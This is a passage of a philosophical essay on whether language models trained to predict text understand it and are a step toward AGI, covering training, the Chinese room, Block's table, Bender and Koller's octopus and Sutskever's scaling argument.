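# Does Predicting the Text of Reasoning Amount to Understanding, and Is It a Step Toward AGI?

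## The training objective and the argument in outline

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, much of which contains reasoning, such as proofs, worked exercises, court judgments and arguments on forums. The trained model can produce reasoning that nobody wrote before, and much of it is correct. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether this amounts to understanding and whether it is a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Sceptics hold that such a model approximates the written appearance of understanding, and that a better approximation brings AGI no closer. Some of their opponents think that nothing can predict human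 text well without modelling whatever produced it. Others think that understanding consists of a set of abilities, and that these systems have many of them.

### Tokens, layers and loss

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is often a word, but it can be part of a word or a punctuation mark. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each with an ID number (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) puts some current vocabularies above 200,000.

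Today's language models use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. A last step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

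Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that govern these steps (GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters of this kind). No human has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers: the program hides the next token, the network gives its probabilities, and a formula scores them against the token that really came. The score is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

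The sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. Here q(i) is the probability the model gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. The terms for the other tokens are therefore zero, and the loss for a single prediction is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss across the whole collection.

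Suppose that after "tomorrow's forecast is for", human writers put "rain" seven times in ten and "snow" three times in ten. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.7 and snow 0.3 has a loss of 0.36 (minus the natural log of 0.7) when the next word is "rain" and 1.20 when it is "snow", for an average of 0.61. A model that gives rain 0.9 and snow 0.1 has a lower loss on rain, 0.11, but its loss on snow is 2.30 and its average is 0.76. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in human writing, and even then it is 0.61, because the writers themselves vary. Training can remove only the second model's extra 0.15, which comes from the mismatch between its probabilities and those frequencies.

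### What the approximation is an approximation of

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the product of this training as an approximation to the conditional distribution of language given context. A lower loss means a closer approximation, so improvement can be measured. Pietsch reports the finding that the loss falls along power laws as developers add parameters, data and computation, which lets them estimate roughly how much of each a given improvement requires.

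The forecast example assumes that the collection holds many copies of the same opening words, but almost any passage longer than a sentence or two occurs only once. For most contexts, then, the network has no frequencies to copy. It still has to give probabilities for what comes next, and the loss formula does not specify what rule it should use.

People on both sides sometimes try to settle this point with the universal approximation theorem, versions of which were proved in 1989 by George Cybenko and, separately, by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. Enthusiasts infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a big enough network can produce it. Some sceptics draw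 the opposite conclusion. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025), a preprint arguing that AGI cannot come from present neural networks at any scale, treats them only as "static function approximators".

Neither conclusion follows, because the theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) note that it doesn't specify how many neurons are needed or guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also distinguishes the theorem from the problem of generalisation, since a network can fit its training sample and still do badly on new cases. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the committed sceptics Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem assumes a fixed region and a stable function to approximate, and they deny that human conduct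 offers either. They accept, however, that the theorem shows that representational capacity is not the bottleneck.

The universal approximation theorem also doesn't settle whether a trained network understands what it predicts. Two networks can give the same probabilities on every training text, compute them in different ways, and give different ones on the first new text. The theorem applies equally to both. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and nobody thinks this explains what a particular polynomial, fitted to particular data, has captured. To find out what a trained network has learned, someone has to test it or examine its internal computations.

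### Stages of training, and what "next-token predictor" describes

Pretraining, or next-token training on a large body of text, produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2 for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). The model continued the sentence with an invented president who had resigned under fire and then won election to Congress in 1887. GPT-2 is a very weak model, as Piper says, but the behaviour makes sense for a predictor because a fragment like that on the web is more often followed by further detail than by an answer.

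Several further stages turn a base model into a product. In instruction tuning, developers train it on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate its responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program checks the model's attempts at, say, a mathematics problem and rewards the correct ones. Lin stresses that these stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model.

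The last of these stages works together with chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), chain of thought started in 2022 as a prompting trick, when people noticed that models did better if given worked examples or told to "think step by step". Developers now train models to do it unprompted. The architecture partly explains why it can help. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) notes that each forward pass generates one token, so a model that writes out twenty lines of working gets many more passes and can use the early lines in the later ones.

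The phrase "next-token predictor" has at least three meanings. It can describe the training objective. In that sense it is exactly true of a base model but incomplete for a finished one, because the later training stages reward something other than guessing what came next in a document. In an article in The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models work by "making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper calls this claim false of systems like ChatGPT.

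A reader replied beneath the article that models at every stage are next-token predictors, and that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions. This is right as a description of the output, since every one of these models produces a probability for each possible next token. But "predict" then loses much of its meaning, because after reinforcement learning the probabilities no longer forecast the next token in any body of text. They are instead a rule for choosing what to write or, where the program can call other software, what to do.

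Finally, the phrase can describe the mechanism, meaning the computation between input and output. Sceptics need this sense if "it only predicts the next token" is to show that a model does not think, but neither the training objective nor the output format shows that the phrase is true of the mechanism. *Predictive Minds* (2023) observed that the trained model is distinct from the process that trained it and need not share that process's goal. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts the description because of the training objective but rejects the word "just". It argues that, by the same reductive standard, one could call the model just a number cruncher, which is also true and also leaves most things out.

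In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander develops this distinction between what trained a system and what the system is. He describes both people and language models as products of nested optimisation. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn by constantly predicting the next sensory input and correcting themselves. In the analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. A child learns to add partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet an adult doing a sum carries the one without thinking about reproduction or prediction. By the same reasoning, a network trained by prediction may do its sums by adding.

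His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as the position in the line on helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, though the loss formula contains nothing about helices. It compares these quantities by rotating the curves.

The analogy shows only that a simple objective doesn't imply a simple mechanism. It doesn't show that the result will be intelligent, since evolution also produced jellyfish. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten rightly noted that such models might never become intelligent, but that saying "it's just a next token predictor" doesn't help settle the question. Predictive coding is also a theory about sense data, not text, and some sceptics consider that difference decisive.

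### Senses of "understanding"

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ambiguity with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. It is unclear which program understands falling objects better.

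Someone who takes understanding to be competence in use will judge it by performance, though seldom by a single score. A wider test can reverse the verdict, because EQUATION still answers when given a time that is not in the table, while LOOK-UP fails. Lin's "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, is a notion of this kind.

Another view is that to understand something is to have the right internal model of it, and test scores are only evidence of such a model. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defines understanding as having an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, is connected to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.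 Under this definition, EQUATION beats LOOK-UP even on the test where LOOK-UP scored higher, because EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time and the table does not.

The remaining sense of understanding concerns reference, the grasp of what words are about. Chen and colleagues treat it as a possible extra requirement on a system's history. On this view, my word "strawberry" refers to strawberries because a chain of causes links my use of it to the fruit. Some philosophers argue that a language model inherits such links from the people who wrote its training text. Others argue that reference requires having senses or intending to communicate. Mind Matters (2025), a news and opinion outlet on natural and artificial intelligence, uses this sense when it says the fundamental roadblock to AGI is that the models don't know what words mean or how words relate to the world.

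A system can have one of these without the others. If its entries are actual measurements, LOOK-UP has a causal connection to falling bodies but no model of them. A student whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it has the model without the competence.

Conscious experience is a separate matter. Some philosophers hold that understanding certain things requires having felt them. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even though she knows the word. There is no accepted account of experience or of how to measure it, but a person can take a position on competence, reference and internal models without one.

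### Definitions of AGI that pull apart

"AGI" is no more settled. Peter Voss, whose definition Bui quotes, wants a system that can autonomously acquire an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills and improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. Bui's own definition is a list. Choose some qualities of intelligence, A₁ to Aₙ, and require

AGI = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ, with every αᵢ greater than 0.

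The notation is less demanding than it looks, because a system must show each quality on the list only to some degree, with no minimum. Bui concedes that the list can be modest enough for existing systems to pass already. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* gives a third account, in which AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the brute force of computers rather than replicate a person, since people also make mistakes on long, tedious puzzles.

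A model that does every job on a long list as well as a professional, but whose weights never change after training, would count as AGI by the list. It would fail Voss's standard because it learns nothing lasting. A bright ten-year-old passes much of Voss's test but fails most lists of professional skills, and no unaided human meets the third account.

### The argument in five steps

The sceptical argument, in the form that the rest of the discussion can cite by number, runs as follows.

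1. Training fits the model to human text, including text in which people reason.
2. Human understanding produced that text, and a system can match a product without the process that made it.
3. So good reasoning text from a model is not evidence that the model understands.
4. General intelligence needs understanding, because no body of text covers every case that a general intelligence would meet.
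5. So a closer match to human text is not progress toward AGI.

Bui endorses nearly all of the argument but asserts more than he proves. Mind Matters gives a version of (4), objecting that developers train models to fix known bad answers but can never anticipate every question.

Two steps in the argument are weaker than they look. Premise (2) says that matching the text without the process is possible. But good text is evidence of understanding to the extent that a system with understanding is more likely to produce it than a system without. To reach (3), the sceptic must therefore show that matching the text without understanding is about as easy as matching it with understanding. The step to (5) also needs more than (3), because the model might understand even if good text is no evidence either way. To reach (5), the sceptic must show that fitting a model to text does not give it understanding.

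The positions differ over which steps they accept. Those who hold that text alone cannot give understanding, a tradition that includes John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, accept (2) and (3) and can stay neutral on (4). By understanding, many of them mean reference, the connection between words and the things they stand for. Those who think good prediction requires understanding reject (2), at least for text as varied as the whole of human writing. According to Pietsch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, holds this view, arguing that to predict the next word, a model has to discover the hidden laws that generated the data. Those who identify understanding with ability reject (3), since they think reliable performance across new cases is understanding rather than just evidence of it.

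Some critics of premise (1) think it describes base models but misdescribes systems that have gone through heavy reinforcement learning. Anyone who defines AGI by a list of tasks can reject premise (4) if they see no reason for the list to include understanding in the sceptic's sense. Others accept (5) without relying on (2) or (3). Landgrebe and Smith argue that a low training loss predicts good performance only while new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and that human life does not follow a single distribution. Someone could find this argument against AGI persuasive and still believe that language models understand a great deal.

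## The view that text alone cannot give understanding

Premise (2) of the sceptical argument, that a system can match a product of human understanding without the process that made it, rests mostly on thought experiments. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block published the two most famous around 1980, both about computer programs in general. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a third, about language models, in 2020. The three have different targets, though people often cite them as if they made the same point. Part of Bender and Koller's story counts against premise (2).

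### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, set out to refute what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer questions like this because it contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

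Searle then imagines doing the computer's job himself, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing he can't read. He gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first purely by their shapes. A third batch comes with rules for which characters to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back the answers. Even if the rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

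Searle then argues that a program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape, and that a person could follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean. A computer following the same rules has nothing relevant that the person lacks. He concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, isn't enough for understanding, because the computer has "a syntax but no semantics".

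Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards the brain as one that does, and he leaves open whether some other chemistry could do the same. He denies only that running the right program is enough. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, he argues, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison is not decisive, because a simulated addition does produce a real sum. Searle would answer that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that "4" means 4. But then the rainstorm comparison will persuade only people who already think that understanding is more like rain than like addition.

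Searle's critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him. Searle argued that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese, and neither would the system, "because the system is just a part of him".

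That inference isn't valid in general. A man may not know how to calculate a ball's path from the images on his retinas, yet part of his brain does it whenever he plays catch. Searle considers a version of this objection in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He says that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with more is that its answers are good, and that the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

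Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese. But he also assumes an answer when he describes the Chinese subsystem as rules for which squiggle follows which. Rules that could handle any question about any story would have to do more, such as keep track of who ordered the hamburger and what state it arrived in. The two sides disagree about whether keeping track of such things amounts to understanding, and the man's failure to understand Chinese isn't evidence either way.

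GPT-3 performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its 175 billion parameters to produce one token. If Searle followed its rules by hand, at one operation a second and without sleep, he would need about 11,000 years per token. This doesn't refute him, since he only needs the case to be possible. But much of the confidence that nothing in the room understands comes from picturing a man with a rulebook and a few sheets of paper, which understates the computation by many orders of magnitude.

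Another group of critics, at Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would have causal links to real hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that this robot reply follows causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of how the two are causally connected. Searle says that its proponents tacitly concede that symbol manipulation isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

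I think this answer is weaker than his answer to Berkeley. If reference depends on causal links, the links between the robot's symbols and hamburgers exist whether or not the man inside knows about them.

Searle thinks a brain has causal powers that the robot lacks. He compares understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, since nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce milk or sugar. He argues that even a computer simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese, because a man could run the same simulation by opening and closing valves on water pipes without understanding Chinese. But Searle never says which causal powers matter, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them.

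Searle's 1980 argument is of limited use in the debate about language models because it applies to every program, whether programmers wrote its rules or gradient descent found them, and whether it learned from text or through a robot body. No discovery about the computations inside a model could count against it, since Searle says that whatever formal principles the computer uses, they won't be sufficient for understanding. The argument also doesn't limit what a program can do, so even a program that did all the science of the next century would not refute it.

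### Block's table of conversations

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against a narrower claim, that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block worked out in detail a counterexample similar to one that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched in 1956.

Imagine that programmers store in a machine every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types sentence A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of those. It can continue this way for the full hour,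 whatever the judge types.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the ability to converse sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produced it. He supports this with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method.

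Block argues that the lookup-table machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort, not because programmers did all its thinking. He says it would be just as unintelligent if the same table had come into existence by cosmic accident. He also says that if engineers gave a machine general principles of learning and problem solving, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's is despite the efforts of their parents. People say of language models, too, that the thinking was done by others, the people who wrote the training text. By Block's standard, a language model should be judged by what it does with that text, not by the text's human origin.

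This separates him from Searle. Block thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols by rule are intelligent, even if a person carries out the rules. He thinks others aren't, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. He states this without defending it. On this view, someone could examine a model's internal computations and find reasons to call it intelligent, which Searle's argument rules out in advance.

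The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and supposes that an hour's test has room for 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A similar calculation for a language model might use 50,000 possible tokens, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, and only 100 positions, which is a paragraph of perhaps 75 English words:

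50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10³⁹⁰ sequences. Most of these sequences are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. But even if only ten tokens were sensible at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ sequences would remain, which is still more than the number of atoms. A training collection of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ different passages of that length, so it lacks almost all of the sensible ones.

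Block answers that he only needs the machine to be logically possible. He is attacking the view that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity for sensible conversation. If that view were true, no possible machine could have the capacity without being intelligent, so the size of the table is no defence of the view. He also speculates that physics may not forbid infinitely divisible matter, in which case the tapes might fit inside a human head, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

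Daniel Dennett suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources needed. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on the internal process. He also asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. Human beings may not meet the first requirement, and a cleverly shrunken version of Block's machine might meet the second. The judge could be limited to Basic English, which has 850 words, and the machine could combine a smaller store of conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which picked out keywords like "father" and turned the user's remarks into questions.

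For actual language models, though, the table's size matters a great deal, because a network of GPT-3's size can't contain anything like it. When the model continues a paragraph that nobody has written before, it must be doing something other than looking up the answer. That doesn't show that it understands the paragraph. It could be using a huge collection of tricks, each a bit better than ELIZA's, and such a system might not count as intelligent either.

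But the step from premise (2) to (3) depends on how easy it is to produce good text without understanding. Block's table is the clearest case of doing so, and its size would make it extremely hard to build. To reach (3), sceptics need a smaller machine that produces good text without understanding, and some reason to think that training produces such a machine.

### The octopus and the bear

*To Dissect an Octopus* traces the next argument to a blog post, a response and a sprawling Twitter discussion in 2018 about whether a system can learn meaning from form alone. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that it can't.

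They define their terms carefully. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. Understanding is working out i from e. For example, a host who closes the window when a guest says "it's cold in here" has worked out the guest's intent.

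Much of the argument follows from these definitions. A language model's training text contains many expressions but no intents, and a learner can't discover how two things are related if it observes only one of them.

The paper became famous for a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

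The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but it knows how B usually replied to messages with similar wording, so it sends back some praise for the idea, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller say that this works only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help, and A would realise that she wasn't talking to B if she survived long enough.

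The octopus argument is that the octopus can't connect its words to coconuts or bears, and that this inability will eventually show in what it writes. Searle and Block make no claim like the second, because they stipulate that their systems give perfect answers.

The second claim has held up less well, since any current chatbot gives sensible advice to someone who reports an angry bear. A defender of the octopus can fairly reply that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas A and B had presumably never discussed them, so a better test would use a predicament that nobody has written about. But then the difference between the octopus and the chatbot is how much each has read, and Bender and Koller deny that quantity is what matters. They consider whether an octopus with enough text could keep producing plausible replies without learning meaning. They object that people constantly have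 new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, much like Block's table. This is a good reason to think that a successful octopus wouldn't be memorising, but not that grasping communicative intent is the only alternative.

Bender gave the view its slogan, "stochastic parrots", a year later. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, describes a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase combines two ideas that are better kept apart. One is that the model's words aren't connected to anything, which is the conclusion of the octopus argument. The other is that the model repeats pieces of what it has read, as a parrot does.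 The octopus argument doesn't establish this claim about mechanism, because an octopus that had never seen a coconut could still work out a great deal about the structure of the islanders' conversations.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described an older version of this worry, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more characters and more definitions, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argues that some words must connect to the world through the ability to pick out what they name by sight or touch, and that definitions can supply the rest. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise a zebra at first sight. Text could therefore teach a huge vocabulary to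 a learner who starts with a modest stock of grounded words, but a model trained only on text has none.

### Other accounts of meaning

In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) recommends that undergraduates who study Bender and Koller's paper engage with the natural counter-arguments to it. Two good ones dispute the paper's account of meaning in nearly opposite ways.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that reference is less central to meaning than the octopus argument assumes. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, yet people understand it. They know that it would run forever without fuel and that anyone selling one is a fraud. On this view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Much text describes these relations, so a model might learn them from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that to find out whether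 a model has done so, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because its architecture, training data and objective are not enough to tell.

The standard problem for theories of this kind comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, the word "water" plays the same role on both but refers to different liquids. Role alone therefore doesn't determine reference. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they are defending meaning without reference. A harder problem for them is that a person's concept of a bear is also tied to the sight of bears and to running away. A text-only model can have at most the part of the role that links the concept to other concepts. How much of the meaning this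 preserves is a matter of degree, and it is surely more for "prime number" than for "itchy".

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, by contrast, keep reference in their account but deny that speakers need direct contact with a thing to refer to it. Their argument also draws on Putnam, who admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the two apart. Similarly, nobody alive has met Aristotle, but a chain of speakers connects today's uses of his name to him. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's training text is also connected to elms and Aristotle, through the people who wrote about them. They argue that this connection may be enough for the model's words to refer.

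Mandelkern and Linzen are right to say "may". Many philosophers think that a speaker must intend to use a word as others do in order to inherit its reference, and it isn't clear that a language model intends anything. But if a model's words do inherit their reference, so do the words in Block's table, because his programmers also belonged to a linguistic community. Block's machine is still no more intelligent than a toaster, so a machine can produce words that refer without being intelligent. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to anyone who says that a model's words can't be about anything. They haven't shown that the model understands those words, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

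### Images and tools

Many current systems receive more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" to include transformers that also process images, code and commands to other software. It defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts to that feedback.

If the octopus could see photographs of bears alongside messages about them, it could connect its words to something other than form. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the other data represent the speakers' intents. A photograph captioned "my brother feeding a bear" shows much of what the writer meant, but a photograph of a courtroom shows less of what a writer means by "justice".

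Tools supply a different kind of connection. Bender and Koller give the example of a system that learns from Java programs without ever seeing what the programs do, and say that nobody could expect it to run one. A model that can execute code does get to see what programs do, because it writes a program, the computer runs it, and the result comes back as text that no human wrote. If the model predicted that the program would print 12 and it prints 13, the result is evidence from the world that the prediction was wrong, though only from a small and well-behaved part of the world. Even without tools, models can learn something about what programs do, because code on the web often comes with tests that state the correct output for a given input. Researchers have since proved formal results about how much meaning a learner can recover from such clues.

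None of this would persuade Searle. A photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers, and he would say that the man in the room has only received more symbols. He gave the same answer to the robot reply. The answer has the same weakness in both cases, because a causal link to bears doesn't depend on whether the man knows about it.

Block's reasoning also applies unchanged to systems that take in images, because he extended his table to robots. He imagines Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible visual experiences in a given time is then finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. But at 100 by 100 dots, a single glance could deliver any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, so the table is an even worse account of a real system that takes in images than of one that takes in only text.

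### What the arguments do for premise (2)

Block's argument supports premise (2) directly, since his machine produces sensible conversation without intelligence. But it shows only that matching the product without the process is logically possible, and the machine's table would be too large to explain how an actual model works. The Chinese room also supports the premise if we accept Searle's verdict about the man who memorised the rulebook, though Searle stipulates that the rulebook exists and doesn't discuss how hard it would be to get one.

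The octopus argument supports at most a claim about reference, that text alone doesn't connect words to the things they stand for. Its bear episode counts against premise (2). If a system without meaning must fail once the questions get hard enough, then no system can fully match human text without meaning, and good answers to hard questions are evidence that a system has some. A sceptic can't use the octopus to argue that language models will fail and then, when they succeed, use Searle to argue that success was never evidence.

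## The view that predicting text well requires understanding

If a system without understanding must eventually fail to match human text, then training a model to match that text ever more closely should push it toward understanding. This idea denies premise (2), and Ilya Sutskever describes a version of it as one of the two ideas OpenAI started with.

### The argument from falling loss

Sutskever explained the idea to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, on the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network that predicts it accurately has learned some representation of the process that produced it. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

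(a) What people write depends on what the world is like and on what they know, want and infer.

(b) These causes leave patterns in text, and a model that misses a pattern has a higher loss than one that captures it.

(c) A model learns easy patterns, such as spelling, early in training. After that, a growing share of the loss it can still reduce comes from patterns that depend on the facts and on the writers' thinking.

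(d) So past some point the loss can fall further only if the model captures those causes.

(e) A model that has captured them understands what it predicts.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), describes step (c) in detail. It measures loss in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and how often spaces occur, reduces this to around 5. Learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", reduces it to below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

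After that, large improvements in the text barely lower the loss. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" loses one bit there, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence. Forgetting that someone in a story has died adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He thinks the gap between a model and that figure is everything the model still gets wrong about causes, people and arguments, so that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

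A model can also lower its loss by memorising, and Gwern accepts that networks do this first. A table of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room in a network than a procedure for addition. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the web also contains longer sums and sums in stories and invoices, so at some point the table takes up more room than the procedure. This is a good reason to expect training to find procedures for things that come up often and in many variations, but a weaker one for things that come up rarely.

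Whether step (e) is true depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding something means having an adequate internal model of it, the step is nearly true by definition. If understanding requires reference, (e) needs a further argument, and Sutskever offers part of one. Networks trained only on text can correctly describe red as more like orange than like blue, so he thinks that visual information gradually makes its way into text, though what takes a few pictures to learn may take an enormous number of words. The example shows that text can teach the relations between colours, but not that a model knows what red looks like, since a person blind from birth can learn the same relations.

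In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023), Sutskever also gave a reason unrelated to loss. He said that if artificial neurons aren't very different from biological ones, then a large network that guesses the next word really well may not be very different from a person speaking. The similarity between the two kinds of neurons is an extra assumption, and not everyone who thinks that prediction requires intelligence accepts his conclusion.

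### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the humans who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author picks 1,009 and 2,003, multiplies them and writes "2,021,027, 1,009, 2,003". Anyone predicting this line from left to right sees 2,021,027 first and has to factor it to know what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, a laptop can do the author's multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method that would let today's computers factor the product.

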